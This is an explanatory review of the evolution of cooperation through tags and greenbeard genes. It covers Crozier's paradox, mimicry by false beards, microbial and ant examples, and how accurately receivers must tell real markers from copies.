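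In Traulsen and Nowak's cultural model, a mutant can jump to any tag. Many real traits change gradually, and Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation by phenotypic similarity*, modeled tags that do too. Each individual's tag is a whole number, and its offspring's tag is either the same or one higher or lower. Cooperators help only individuals with the same number. The population stays in a cluster that wanders along the number line, with some individuals ahead of others.

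In the best case, where tags mutate often and strategies rarely, cooperators in a large population under weak selection outnumber defectors if b/c exceeds 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.15. Even an unlimited supply of tags therefore doesn't lower the threshold to 1 if each mutation can reach only a neighbouring tag. When tags lie along a single line, two lineages that have drifted apart can easily drift back to the same tag, so a defector can end up with a cooperator's tag.

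Later work extended this model to tags with several independent features. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (Kroumi, 2026) added cooperators who can't always tell who matches them. A cooperator helps someone whose tag is d steps away from its own with probability e^(−αd), where α measures how sharply it discriminates. A cooperator with a large α helps only exact matches. If α is zero, it helps everyone, and no ratio of benefit to cost is high enough for selection to favor cooperation.

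Sharper discrimination always lowered the threshold, because help to partners with more distant tags is less likely to reach other cooperators. Suppose that, on average, one offspring per generation picks its strategy at random and three move to a neighbouring tag. For tags with a very large number of features, Kroumi's formula then gives a threshold of 1.55 if cooperators help only exact matches. If they also help partners one step away 61% of the time, the threshold rises to about 2.47. Cooperation can therefore survive imperfect recognition if the benefit is large enough.

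Extra features also helped, because lineages that mutate in different features move apart and seldom meet again. With two or more features, the threshold fell towards 1 as tag mutation became very frequent. It grew without limit as tag mutation became rare, because cooperators and defectors kept sharing the same few tags. It also grew without limit when strategies mutated very often, because new defectors kept appearing among the cooperators.

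In all three analyses, therefore, cooperation does better when tags change quickly and strategies change slowly. It is unclear whether real populations meet these conditions. Sigmund pointed out in 2009 that the results depend heavily on how mutation works and that data on this were lacking. The missing data matter because the ratio of u to v can move the threshold from just above 1 to the hundreds. For human groups, the relevant data would include how fast dialects and other social markers change and how fast outsiders pick them up.

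### What turnover looks like

When the agents in Abolhasani and colleagues' simulation played the Prisoner's Dilemma, they never settled on one signal. Whenever exploiters copied a successful signal, selection favored a different one. Common signals tended to subtract less from the sender's payoff, but some that subtracted a lot also became common because the cooperation they brought in more than made up for the loss. A signal's net effect on payoff predicted its frequency better than the amount it subtracted.

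Cooperation did best when the rules for responding to signals mutated slowly and the signals mutated at a moderate rate. This roughly fits the tag models. Agents kept useful responses long enough to benefit, while new signals continued to appear. On a grid, successful signals lasted longer but in patches, since a signal could survive in one neighbourhood after failing elsewhere. In the Stag Hunt, new signals stopped replacing old ones, and the population settled on a few that took little from the sender's payoff.

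So cooperators can stay ahead in these models, but only by switching markers. Each marker fails once enough defectors have it, and cooperation persists because defectors haven't yet adopted some of the others. A population therefore needs a steady supply of different markers, but helping those who share a marker may reduce that supply.

### Tags as a reason to refuse

Tags can also reduce cooperation. García, van Veelen and Traulsen (2014), in *Evil green beards*, combined tags with assortment, the tendency of individuals to meet their own type. At low assortment, they found the familiar cycles between tag-based cooperation and defection. At high assortment, individuals used tags to withhold help from those who didn't share them, even though cooperators who help everyone already do better than defectors under those conditions.

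The payoffs from the running example show how this can happen. Suppose everyone meets their own type half the time and a random member of the population otherwise. If everyone helps everyone, they all earn 2. A rare defector earns 0 with its own type and 3 with the others, an average of 1.5, so it doesn't spread. But a rare newcomer with a new tag, who helps only those with the same tag, earns 2 with its own type and 3 with everyone else, an average of 2.5, so it spreads.

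Once the whole population has the new tag, everybody receives help again and the average returns to 2. Helping only those with the tag now means helping everyone, so selection no longer acts against indiscriminate helpers. If enough of them accumulate by chance, another newcomer with a different tag can exploit them. Low-tolerance mutants in Riolo and colleagues' simulation similarly exploited a cluster whose tolerance had drifted upwards.

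However, more variety in tags doesn't always favour those who help only their own kind. In *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*, Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025) simulated agents on a grid where some sites were uninhabitable. The agents played the Snowdrift game, in which an agent facing a defector does better by helping than by defecting too. They could help everyone, only those with their own tag, only those with a different tag, or nobody.

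When agents gave up little by helping and the empty sites were scattered or only moderately clustered, a greater variety of tags sharply reduced the number of agents who helped only their own kind. Agents who helped everyone became dominant, even from starting mixes that favoured other strategies. One reason, judging by the payoffs, may be that with many tags, two agents who help only their own kind will usually have different tags, so both refuse and both get nothing, the worst result in this game. An agent who helps everyone avoids that result with every partner.

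## Does helping those with the same marker use up the variety of markers?

Cooperators can escape mimics by switching markers only if the population has several markers. In 1986 the biologist Ross Crozier argued that helping those with one's own marker removes this variety, a problem biologists call Crozier's paradox. Individuals with a common marker meet more partners who match them, so they receive more help and leave more offspring, which makes their marker even more common. Eventually everyone has it, and a match no longer provides any information about a partner.

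Crozier was writing about marine invertebrates, some of which have many markers. Colonies of the star tunicate, a small sea animal, fuse with neighbours that share at least one version of a recognition gene. *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* reports between 80 and 300 versions of this gene in populations around the world. Crozier concluded that selection for something other than recognition must be preserving this variety.

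### How a common marker takes over

Suppose 70% of a population is blue and 30% is orange, and everyone helps only those of the same colour. If they meet at random, with b = 3 and c = 1, blue individuals earn 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 per encounter and orange ones 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. In replicator dynamics, the blue share, x, changes at a rate of

(b − c)x(1 − x)(2x − 1),

which is positive when x is above one half and negative when it is below. This is positive frequency dependence, meaning that a marker does better the more common it is. An even split is a balance point, but any chance departure from it grows. Starting from 30%, orange falls to 1% in about 2.4 units of time.

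The average payoff rises from 1.16 to nearly 2 as this happens. But helpers then cannot exclude a defector born among them, as with a greenbeard that everyone carries.

Splitting the population into groups doesn't remove the problem. Rousset and Roze (2007), in *Constraints on the Origin and Maintenance of Genetic Kin Recognition*, modelled small groups linked by migration, with separate genes for the marker and for helping. Under weak selection, they got the expression above, multiplied by the share of helpers and a positive factor for the group structure. Marker variety would be stable only if c exceeded b, but then selection wouldn't favour helping.

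Something similar may have happened in ants, according to *Crozier’s paradox revisited*, a review by Holman, van Zweden and colleagues (2013). Ants attack intruders whose odour is unfamiliar, so colonies with rare odours may suffer more attacks. Among Argentine ants, colonies with little genetic variety attack more genetically varied colonies, which respond comparatively passively. A loss of variety in recognition genes may also explain supercolonies, in which the ants of a whole population cooperate.

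### Why mimics gather on common markers

In 1990 the biologist Alan Grafen replied that Crozier had left out defectors. A rare marker is good evidence of kinship, but a common one is poor evidence, so defectors do well with it. The University of Oxford's *Solving ‘Crozier’s paradox’ shows genetic kin recognition can evolve easily* compares markers to surnames. Two people called Smith are probably unrelated, but two called Fernsby may well be family.

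Suppose that in the blue and orange population, a quarter of an individual's encounters are with relatives who share all its genes, and the rest are with random members of the population. Scott, Grafen and West (2023) use the same proportions in *Host–parasite coevolution and the stability of genetic kin recognition*. A blue individual then meets a match with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.775, and 32% of its matches are relatives. An orange individual meets a match with probability 0.475, and 53% of its matches are relatives.

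A helper gets help from its relatives, who are helpers too, but it loses something each time it helps an individual with the same marker. Compared with a blue defector, a blue helper gains 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and loses 0.775, so it ends up 0.025 behind. An orange helper ends up 0.275 ahead of an orange defector. Helping is advantageous here only if fewer than two thirds of the population have the helper's marker. Mimics therefore spread among blue individuals, and helpers spread among orange ones.

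Rare markers can have the advantage when a smaller share of those with the common marker help, which is a form of negative frequency dependence. Helpers give only to their own colour, so a colour's average payoff is (b − c) multiplied by the chance that its members meet a match and by the share of them who help. If everyone helps, blue, the more common colour, earns 1.55 and orange earns 0.95. If all orange individuals help, orange does better once fewer than 61% of blue individuals do.

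But blue may take over long before then. At the start, blue earns 0.6 more than orange, while blue mimics earn only 0.025 more than blue helpers. Sexual reproduction also keeps breaking up the association between orange and helping.

Rousset and Roze looked for cases in which the advantage of rare markers was nevertheless strong enough. In one, groups had six members, a tenth of the genes in each group came from outside, and the genes for marker and helping separated in 5% of births. Two markers could then coexist if the benefit of helping was neither too small nor too large. With a cost of 0.025, the benefit could be at most about 0.277. If the genes for marker and helping separated in more than 20% of births, coexistence was possible only in groups of two. If a quarter of the genes in each group came from outside, coexistence was impossible in groups larger than two, however rarely the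 genes for marker and helping separated. With three markers, they found no stable mix.

Mutation made it easier to keep a variety of markers. With one mutation per 100,000 or 10,000 births, markers and helping rose and fell in cycles, and with one per 1,000 they settled at a steady mix. Rousset and Roze suggest that this fits Jansen and van Baalen's simulation, which also had mutation and in which many beard colours coexisted. But helping was usually common only when groups were small and isolated and the two genes seldom separated. In *Social evolution*, a commentary published the same year, Gardner and West (2007) called genetic kin recognition "inherently unstable" and used this to explain why it is rare.

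### Searching for a match

West later helped to revise that view. In *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier’s paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, Scott, Grafen and West (2022) pointed out that earlier models gave each individual only one potential partner, so it lost the opportunity to help if that partner didn't match. Many animals can move on and try someone else, which gives those with rare markers time to find each other.

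In their model, an individual that meets a mismatched partner tries again with probability α. If F is the chance that a partner shares the marker through common ancestry and x is the marker's frequency, the chance of eventually finding a match is

(F + (1 − F)x) / (1 − α(1 − x)(1 − F)).

With F = 0.25, this gives the following results for the two colours. The last column excludes the cost of searching and is calculated as if all orange individuals help.

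| Chance of trying again (α) | Blue finds a match | Orange finds a match | Orange does better if the share of blue helpers is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 93% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Searching removes the advantage of common markers but doesn't make them better evidence of kinship. If individuals can search indefinitely without penalty, selection favours orange when mimics are even slightly more common among blue individuals. As orange spreads, mimics become more common among orange individuals too, and the two colours' payoffs converge.

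Scott and colleagues tested this with a benefit of 0.3, a cost of 0.1, groups of 30 and up to 100 markers, with no mutation to create new ones. They counted recognition as stable if more than ten markers survived and more than 40% of individuals were helpers. When searching was free and unlimited, recognition was stable wherever helping only those who match did better than helping everyone or nobody. That requires

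R_tag b − c − (b − c)R_comp > 0,

where R_tag is the relatedness between matching partners and R_comp is relatedness to the individuals whose offspring lose out when a helped neighbour has more. If those competitors are unrelated, this is Hamilton's rule again. If R_comp is 0.2, the threshold of one third at b = 3 and c = 1 rises to about 0.47.

Markers stayed varied even when search costs were high. With α at 0.999 and a cost of 0.0009 per new attempt, an individual with an extremely rare marker and hardly any relatives nearby could lose 0.9 in total, nine times the cost of helping. Recognition was still stable in more than half of the cases in which selective helping was beneficial. Searching is costly for those with rare markers, but it doesn't reduce the help they receive.

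A low α is more damaging. In the 2023 model, variety didn't build up at a marker with no other function when α was 0.99. By the formula above, even bearers of the rarest marker would then have a 97% chance of finding a match. The model let the genes for marker and helping separate freely. This weakens the advantage of rare markers, so a small shortfall in matches may have been enough to cancel it. In the 2022 model, variety often lasted at lower values of α, and under strong selection it sometimes lasted without any searching.

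The equations also assume that an individual can always find a match, but in a real group of 30, only one individual may carry a rare marker. Simulations of finite populations gave broadly similar results. Scott and colleagues expect α to be high in birds and mammals that choose whom to help, and lower in bacteria. Searching seems a less natural explanation for star tunicates, whose colonies stay where they settle.

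### Selection for something else

Crozier himself proposed that rare markers have some advantage unrelated to helping. Rousset and Roze found that such an advantage can preserve variety, but it must be larger when helping brings a larger net benefit and when more individuals help. Variety can therefore persist while helpers are scarce and then collapse as helping spreads.

Mate choice could give rare markers an advantage. Animals that avoid mating with relatives may use the same markers to choose whom to help and whom to avoid as mates. Those with rare markers would then have more potential partners. Holman and colleagues simulated 10,000 individuals in groups of six, with five versions of a marker gene. Under random mating, one version after another became more common along with the gene for helping, then declined as mimics with the same marker spread. When individuals mated with partners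 with different markers wherever possible, several versions persisted at similar frequencies.

That result depended on a large bonus of six extra offspring for pairs with different markers, as many as a mother who neither gave nor received help would otherwise have had. Without the bonus, if helpers required both copies of the marker gene to match, variety disappeared whenever helping spread. Variety persisted better if one matching copy was enough, because an individual with one rare and one common version still got help through the common one. Mating between unlike types preserves rare versions by pairing them with common ones more often.

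Disease could also favour rare markers, since parasites tend to adapt to the most common hosts. If an individual's chance of infection equals the frequency of its marker, a blue individual's chance is 0.4 higher than an orange one's. If everyone helps and nobody searches, blue's advantage from helping is 0.6, so orange does better only if an infection lowers payoff by more than 1.5.

In a 2023 model by Scott and colleagues, disease preserved marker variety only if parasites adapted quickly and did moderate or severe harm. Parasites that adapted slowly were still adapted to markers that had been common generations earlier, so the most common current marker could take over. Very harmful parasites caused large swings in marker frequencies unless they adapted almost immediately. Using a resistance gene as a marker could also make the population more prone to infection, because helping those with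 the same marker reduced the gene's variety.

A second gene could avoid this problem. When either a resistance gene or a gene with no other function could serve as the marker in the model, selection favoured whichever had more variety. Helping first spread among individuals who used the resistance gene to recognise relatives. Rare versions of the other gene were already more common among helpers, so they spread along with helping. That gene could then become the marker, and helping would no longer reduce the variety of the resistance gene.

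The evidence for outside selection is mixed. Female mice are more likely to nest with females whose major histocompatibility complex (MHC), a cluster of immune genes, resembles their own. But relatives also resemble each other at many other genes. In 2015, Green and colleagues varied the candidate markers separately while controlling for overall relatedness, and found that mice recognised kin by a urinary protein and not by the MHC.

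In star tunicates, young with two identical copies of the recognition gene die more often, for unknown reasons, and this helps preserve the gene's variety. Rousset and Roze also cited a report that kin recognition in a social amoeba was linked to its mating type. Later work overturned that report by finding the amoeba's highly variable recognition genes on a different chromosome from its mating-type gene. The evidence for such a link is stronger in some fungi, where one gene affects both mating and fusion with neighbours.

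### Telling the explanations apart

Neither the survival of many markers nor their age shows which of these processes preserves them. *The fester locus in Botryllus schlosseri experiences selection* describes a test for versions of a recognition gene that are more closely related to versions in another species than to others in their own. Such versions probably arose before the species split, and selection has preserved them since. Finding them would be good evidence that variety has a lasting advantage, but it wouldn't show whether the advantage came from helping, mating or disease.

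Mate choice at fertilisation doesn't seem to explain the variety in star tunicates' recognition gene. When researchers crossed tunicates with known versions of the gene, pairs with similar versions produced as many offspring as pairs with dissimilar ones.

Researchers could test the search explanation by recording how many potential partners individuals meet before helping one, and whether those with rare markers receive as much help as others. They could also check whether helpers are more common among those with rare markers. In the 2022 model, however, this difference fades as the markers' payoffs converge, so a survey of a settled population might miss it. Introducing a rare marker and tracking its spread would be a better test.

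Disease is harder to rule out as the source of the variety. If parasites preserve variety in the marker directly, they should infect bearers of common or recently common markers most often. But if a separate resistance gene keeps the marker varied, the marker may have no effect on infection. The mouse experiment is therefore evidence against the MHC being the marker, but parasites could still maintain the urinary protein's variety. Keeping some populations free of parasites for many generations would test both possibilities, because the marker should lose variety faster in those populations than in exposed ones.

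## Which greenbeard genes exist, and what stops false beards?

Biologists have found likely greenbeard genes in ants, yeasts, bacteria and social amoebae. In theory, a false beard does better than a helping greenbeard at any frequency. A greenbeard should therefore last only if false beards seldom arise, or if they lose something important by not helping.

### Genes that rarely separate

One of the first greenbeards biologists identified harms ants without the gene instead of helping those with it. Some colonies of the red fire ant have one egg-laying queen and others have many. In colonies with many, every laying queen has one copy each of two versions, B and b, of a gene called Gp-9. Keller and Ross found in *Selfish genes* (1998) that workers cause this by killing maturing queens that have no b.

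Keller and Ross kept young queens apart from other queens for three days, which triggers egg-laying, and then returned them to their colonies. Workers attacked 61% of the queens with two copies of B aged 7 to 10 days, and ten of the eleven aged 11 to 14 days. They attacked none of the 618 queens with at least one b. When the researchers let attacks continue, the queen died within 15 minutes.

The attackers mostly had the b version too. Carriers made up 79% of the workers around attacked queens and 66% of those around other queens. The true difference is probably larger, because workers crowded so tightly around the victims that the samples included bystanders. Carriers were underrepresented among workers that attacked ants of another species, so they weren't simply more aggressive.

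The marker seems to be an odour. Nestmates killed four of the ten workers that Keller and Ross had rubbed against queens without b, but none of the ten rubbed against queens with b. Killing queens without b raises the share of young ants that inherit b, but b can't take over completely, because females with two copies die early.

In fire ants, a false beard would be a version of the gene that gives queens the protective odour without making workers attack. It might have an advantage, since nestmates sometimes turned on the attackers, who had apparently picked up the victim's smell. But recombination is unlikely to produce one. According to *Evolution of Olfactory Functions on the Fire Ant Social Chromosome*, the two versions differ across a supergene, a stretch of 13 million DNA letters that doesn't recombine, so genes for odour and attack within it stay together. This linkage makes false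 beards rarer, but a mutation could still disable the attack alone.

It is unclear which genes in the region produce the greenbeard effect. Keller and Ross ruled out one gene near Gp-9 because workers killed queens whichever versions of it the queens carried. *GP-9s Are Ubiquitous Proteins Unlikely Involved in Olfactory Mediation of Social Organization* argues that the Gp-9 protein doesn't detect the odour. The lack of recombination may also harm the ants. *Unexpected patterns of segregation distortion at a selfish supergene* (2018) lists harmful mutations among the region's features, and these may be why ants with two copies of b die.

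False beards seem to be common where the genes can separate. Bruce, Barona-Gómez and Hoskisson (2026), in *Considering internal conflict in the face of natural product biosynthesis*, suggest that antibiotic genes in the soil bacterium *Streptomyces* act as harming greenbeards. A strain with the whole gene cluster makes an antibiotic and resists it, so it kills neighbours without the cluster and spares those with it. But resistance genes also occur outside these clusters. A strain with only the resistance gene survives the antibiotic and benefits when its competitors die, without using resources to make it.

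Many wild strains resist antibiotics they don't make. *Streptomyces coelicolor*, for example, resists chloramphenicol. Nobody has yet studied whether such strains evolved as cheats, so this is only suggestive evidence that linkage matters. Bruce and colleagues also point to models of similar bacterial toxins, in which resistant non-producers helped several toxins coexist.

### When the marker is also the help

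In some microbes, one molecule acts as the marker, detects it in others and provides the help. Cells with a sticky surface protein form a clump, which protects them. A cell without the protein saves the resources needed to make it but is less likely to end up in a clump.

Brewer's yeast has a greenbeard gene, FLO1. Most laboratory yeasts don't clump, because early geneticists bred them to be easier to handle. In *FLO1 Is a Variable Green Beard Gene that Drives Biofilm-like Cooperation*, Smukalla, Caldara and colleagues (2008) switched the gene on in a laboratory strain, and the cells formed balls 5 to 8 millimetres wide. Twice as many clumped cells as free ones survived ethanol, and over a hundred times as many survived peroxide or an antifungal drug. Clumping made no difference to survival in freezing and slightly reduced it in heat. When they sliced clumps after a chemical treatment, the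 dead cells were on the outside and the inner ones were alive.

The FLO1 protein binds to sugars in the walls of yeast cells, including cells that don't make the protein. A producer can therefore bind to a non-producer, but two producers can each bind to the other. Smukalla and colleagues found that producers stuck mainly to other producers, however different the rest of their genomes were.

Fission yeast, a distant relative, evolved clumping separately through a gene called gsf2. In *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, Wu and Han (2026) found that cells with the gene switched on (producers) grew more slowly in ordinary conditions than cells without it, so making the gene's protein is a disadvantage there. To test whether non-producers harm producers, they grew producers in acid, either alone or in an even mix with non-producers. If non-producers did no harm, the mix should have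 contained half as many producers as the pure culture. It contained significantly fewer than half at 36, 60 and 72 hours.

Even so, the non-producers didn't take over. In another even mix, producers made up over 80% of the cells in clumps after 36 hours but under 20% of the free cells. When non-producers started at about 1% of the population, their share fell in acid and stayed near 1% in ordinary conditions. The steady share in ordinary conditions is a little surprising, since producers grow more slowly there.

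These non-producers lack the marker and get into clumps by chance, so they aren't false beards. Wu and Han argue that a true false beard would be hard to evolve, because one gene controls the marker, the recognition and the help. A partial one seems possible, however, because the gene varies in length and some versions work less well. Wu and Han mixed two strains whose proteins had 16 and 34 copies of a repeated segment. The strain with 16 copies gradually became more common in the clumps and survived acid better, so cells with the less effective version also lost some of the protection.

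The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* uses a surface receptor, TraA, to choose partners for exchanging fats and proteins. When two cells have matching receptors, their outer membranes fuse briefly and they share these materials about equally. Pathak, Wei and colleagues (2013), in *Molecular Recognition by a Polymorphic Cell Surface Receptor Governs Cooperative Behaviors*, tested 17 wild strains and found five main groups whose members exchanged material with one another. In all 94 pairs they tested in both directions, either both cells received material or neither did. Giving a strain another strain's version of the receptor gene changed its partners accordingly.

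A matching receptor can keep a cell from being killed. A related species, *Myxococcus fulvus*, killed every detectable cell of a laboratory strain within a day. When the laboratory strain had the *M. fulvus* receptor, over 10,000 cells per sample survived, probably because *M. fulvus* passed them some immunity.

A cell with TraA can't receive material without also giving some, but the receptor doesn't control the quality of what the cell gives. Pathak and colleagues found that mutants that couldn't move because they lacked certain proteins began to move after getting those proteins from partners with the same receptor. In other mixes, immobile strains stopped mobile strains with the same receptor from spreading. Pathak and colleagues weren't looking for cheats, but their results suggest that one might work by keeping the receptor and making less of the proteins it shares.

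### Cheating in the social amoeba

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* has two candidate greenbeards. Its cells live separately while they have food. When they starve, thousands gather into a single body, in which about 80% become spores and 20% die to form a stalk that helps the spores disperse. A strain that avoids the stalk in a mixed group can leave more spores while its partners leave fewer.

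The first candidate, csA, encodes a protein that sticks to copies of itself on other cells. In *Single-gene greenbeard effects in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum*, Queller, Ponte and colleagues (2003) mixed normal cells with cells that lacked the gene. The normal cells were more altruistic, but because they stuck together, the benefits went mainly to other normal cells. Cells without the protein could cheat once in the group, but on soil they often failed to join it. But the gene doesn't vary between strains, so cells can't use it to tell one natural strain from another.

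The second candidate is a pair of highly variable neighbouring genes. One, tgrC1, encodes a surface protein that serves as the signal, and the other, tgrB1, encodes its receptor. Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues (2017), in *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba*, studied 20 strains from one area of North Carolina and found 18 versions of each gene. They mixed the strains in 207 pairings and checked whether both strains contributed spores to the same fruiting bodies, which are made of stalk and spores. In 167 pairings, the strains at least partly separated.

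Difference in the two tgr genes predicted how far two strains separated (a correlation of 0.49), but overall genetic difference didn't (0.09). The tgr difference accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, but sequence difference is a crude measure of how well a signal fits a receptor. When Gruenheit and colleagues measured how strongly the proteins of four strains bound each other, weaker binding predicted greater separation almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.98 across six pairings.

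Separation also had a benefit. Strains that separate on soil mix on agar, but the slugs they formed there didn't travel as far as expected from how each strain moved alone. Slugs formed by compatible strains moved as far as expected.

This study showed which strains cooperate, but not that the genes affect altruism. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky, 2024) tested that by altering the TgrB1 receptor. In one strain, a mutation kept the receptor active even without a signal. When these mutants were mixed evenly with normal cells, they moved into the regions that form the stalk, and the normal cells made about 24% more spores than they would have alone. With another mutation of this kind, the increase was 33%.

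Deleting the receptor gene had the opposite effect. These mutants still had the signal, so they were in effect engineered false beards. They mostly avoided the stalk, and their normal partners made 24% fewer spores. The output of partners with the permanently active receptor fell further, from 4.9 million spores to 3.1 million.

Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues made mutants with each of two signal types and mixed them with normal cells of each type. Mutants of both types exploited normal cells of their own type but not of the other. A mutant lacking both signal genes didn't cheat at all, so a cheat needs the right marker to get access to its victims.

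### Cheats among themselves

Under 3% of the mutants without the receptor became spores when they developed alone. They made over seven times as many spores when mixed with normal cells, probably because they responded to other signals from those cells. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues suggest that the mutants' low spore production when alone is why the mutation hasn't turned up in the wild strains sequenced so far. Even if the mutation spread in mixed groups, it would do badly whenever mutants developed only with each other.

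The mutant also doesn't match the false beard described in theory, which always does better than a helper would with the same partners. In an even mix, the mutant made no more than half of the spores, so its share of the population wouldn't have grown even there, although its partners suffered.

Another amoeba gene, dimA, shows the same kind of protection without being a greenbeard. *Pleiotropy as a mechanism to stabilize cooperation* (2004) describes cells that lack this gene and so can't respond to a chemical that makes cells form stalk. They should have gained by avoiding the stalk, but in mixed groups they also largely failed to become spores. Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, can protect cooperation if a mutation that stops a cell from helping also damages something the cell needs.

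This protection isn't complete. Some other amoeba mutants cheat in mixed groups but still make plenty of spores alone. If such a mutation arises outside the tgr genes, the cheat keeps its original signal and a working receptor, so it matches its former partners perfectly. The tgr genes then protect only strains with other tgr types.

Cheats can end up surrounded by other cheats simply because offspring stay close to their parents. Bingham, Sur and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of cooperator recognition on competition among clones*, simulated yeast-like colonies in which cooperators started with half the growth rate of cheats. Cooperators who helped all their neighbours could still increase their share, but only when the help was strong. Those who helped only each other increased their share with much weaker help, even when it could raise their growth rate only to about that of the cheats.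 Recognition made the most difference in dense colonies and when cheats outnumbered cooperators.

### Altruism or mutual benefit?

In many of these cases, it is unclear whether helpers lose anything by helping. If a cell gains more than it loses by sticking to other cells, it is worse off if it stops. Mimicry then has no advantage, much as in the coordination game described earlier, and the absence of false beards would be weak evidence that the marker can resist them.

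The yeasts are hard to classify for this reason. Cells on the outside of a clump die and shield those inside, which looks like altruism, but they would have been exposed to the same chemicals if they had stayed free. Wu and Han grew producers and non-producers separately in acid and found that producers grew faster and reached higher numbers. This shows that a population of producers does better than one without any (b − c > 0), but not whether a single cell in a clump would do better by not producing the protein.

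The decline of rare non-producers in acid doesn't settle whether production is altruistic either. Producers may have done better because clumps excluded the others, or because the protein directly benefits the cell that makes it. A better test would use a cell that others hold on to as firmly as they hold a producer, but that doesn't use its own resources to make the protein. If that cell did better than the producers around it, production would be altruistic.

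TraA may also be a case of mutual benefit, since both cells receive material. Even in the amoeba, the evidence for altruism is incomplete. Stalk cells die, but the mutants with the permanently active receptor made about as many spores in mixed groups as they did alone. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues suggest that the extra stalk cells may have come from cells that would otherwise have become neither stalk nor spore. If so, the mutants helped their partners with little or no loss to their own reproduction. The harm from mixing that Gruenheit and colleagues measured needn't involve cheating, since two honest strains could form a slow slug simply because they develop differently.

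The tgr genes may also serve partly as ordinary kin-recognition genes. Each of the 20 strains had its own combination of the two genes, so cells with identical combinations in that sample belonged to the same strain. But overall relatedness didn't predict which different strains would mix, which is what one would expect from a greenbeard.

### Greenbeards that everyone has

A successful greenbeard can be very hard to find because once every individual has it, biologists can't compare carriers with non-carriers. Keller and Ross argue that greenbeards should usually vary within a population only briefly, while they are spreading. The fire ant gene is an exception because having two copies is lethal. In bacteria this period may be especially short, because they multiply quickly and can pass genes directly to one another.

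Researchers detected the effect of csA by deleting the gene, since every natural strain seems to have it. Crosses between populations may reveal other such genes. Ågren and Clark note that selfish genes that have spread to a whole population often show their effects only in hybrids, because some of the offspring lack them. Known greenbeards are therefore probably a biased sample, with too many genes that come in several versions or have been kept from spreading to the whole population, and too few that have already done so.

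## How well must receivers tell real markers from copies?

In most of the models so far, a mimic's marker looks exactly like a cooperator's, so the only defence is to change markers. Outside the models, though, many copies are slightly imperfect. A receiver that sometimes notices the difference can turn some mimics away, though it will also turn away some real cooperators by mistake. How accurate receivers have to be depends on how common cooperators are.

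### The accuracy cooperators need

Let h be the probability that a cooperator accepts, and so helps, another cooperator, and f the probability that it accepts a defector. If everyone meets at random and a share x of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are:

- Cooperators earn xh(b − c) − (1 − x)fc.
- Defectors earn xfb.

Cooperators do better when hx(b − c) is larger than f[xb + (1 − x)c], which means

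h/f > [xb + (1 − x)c] / [x(b − c)].

The right-hand side equals 1 + c/[x(b − c)], which is always above 1, so a marker can be informative and still fall below the required ratio. With b = 3 and c = 1, the required ratio is 1.5 when nearly everyone cooperates, 2 when half do, 6 when a tenth do and 51 when one in a hundred does.

The required ratio rises when cooperators are rare because they mostly meet defectors. They lose c each time they accept a defector, and they have few chances to make up for it by meeting each other. If receivers accept 90% of cooperators and 10% of defectors, a ratio of 9, cooperators do better than defectors once they exceed about 6% of the population. Below that share, they decline.

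Starting cooperation therefore takes much better recognition than keeping it. With h at 0.9, cooperation in an established population lasts until mimics are accepted 60% of the time (f = 0.6). But if cooperators have fallen to a tenth of the population, they recover only if f is below 0.15. Between those two values, cooperation survives only where it is already common. A population that loses cooperation to better mimics therefore won't regain it if the copies become only a little worse.

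Assortment makes it easier for cooperation to start. If cooperators meet their own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise, the required ratio for very rare cooperators is (1 − r)c/[r(b − c)]. With r at only 0.1 and b = 3c, the ratio is 4.5. Without assortment, it grows indefinitely as cooperators become rarer.

The same inequality applies to the tag model in which cooperators can't always tell whose tag matches theirs. Kroumi's expression for the direction of selection reduces to it if h is the average probability that a cooperator helps another cooperator and f is the average probability that a cooperator helps a defector.

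### Why receivers shouldn't be as strict as possible

Kroumi's threshold always fell as discrimination became sharper, but it concerns only whether selection favours cooperators, not how much help they exchange, and stricter receivers exchange less. Suppose a receiver scores each partner's marker. The scores of real and copied markers follow bell curves of the same width, but real markers average two standard deviations higher. The receiver accepts any partner whose score is above a cutoff, measured in standard deviations above the average copy. The last two columns show how much more cooperators earn than defectors, with b = 3 and c = 1.

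| Cutoff | Cooperators accepted (h) | Defectors accepted (f) | h/f | Advantage when a tenth cooperate | Advantage when nearly all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | −0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 5.3 | −0.02 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 22 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 118 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

Raising the cutoff always improves the ratio but also rejects more real cooperators. At a cutoff of 3, receivers almost never help a defector, but they refuse 84% of cooperators, so nearly all the gains from cooperation disappear. The advantage is greatest at a cutoff of about 1.9 when a tenth of the population cooperates and about 1.2 when nearly everyone does, so cooperators should be strict while they are rare and relax as they become common. At the best cutoff, the likelihood of that score for a real marker divided by its likelihood for a copy equals the required ratio.

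### Birds that check their eggs

The best-measured natural contest over copied signals is between host birds and brood parasites, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests. At least 60% of cuckoo eggs mimic those of one or more host species, according to *Egg Spots Are Important Cues for Egg Recognition in Barn Swallows*. A host can mistakenly accept a parasite's egg or throw out one of its own, just as a cooperator can accept a defector or reject another cooperator.

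More than a century ago, the naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that hosts could protect themselves if each female's eggs looked different from other females' eggs. A parasite's egg might then match the eggs of a few females but not most. Biologists call these individual patterns signatures. A good signature should vary little within a clutch, so that the mother recognises all her eggs, but vary a lot between females.

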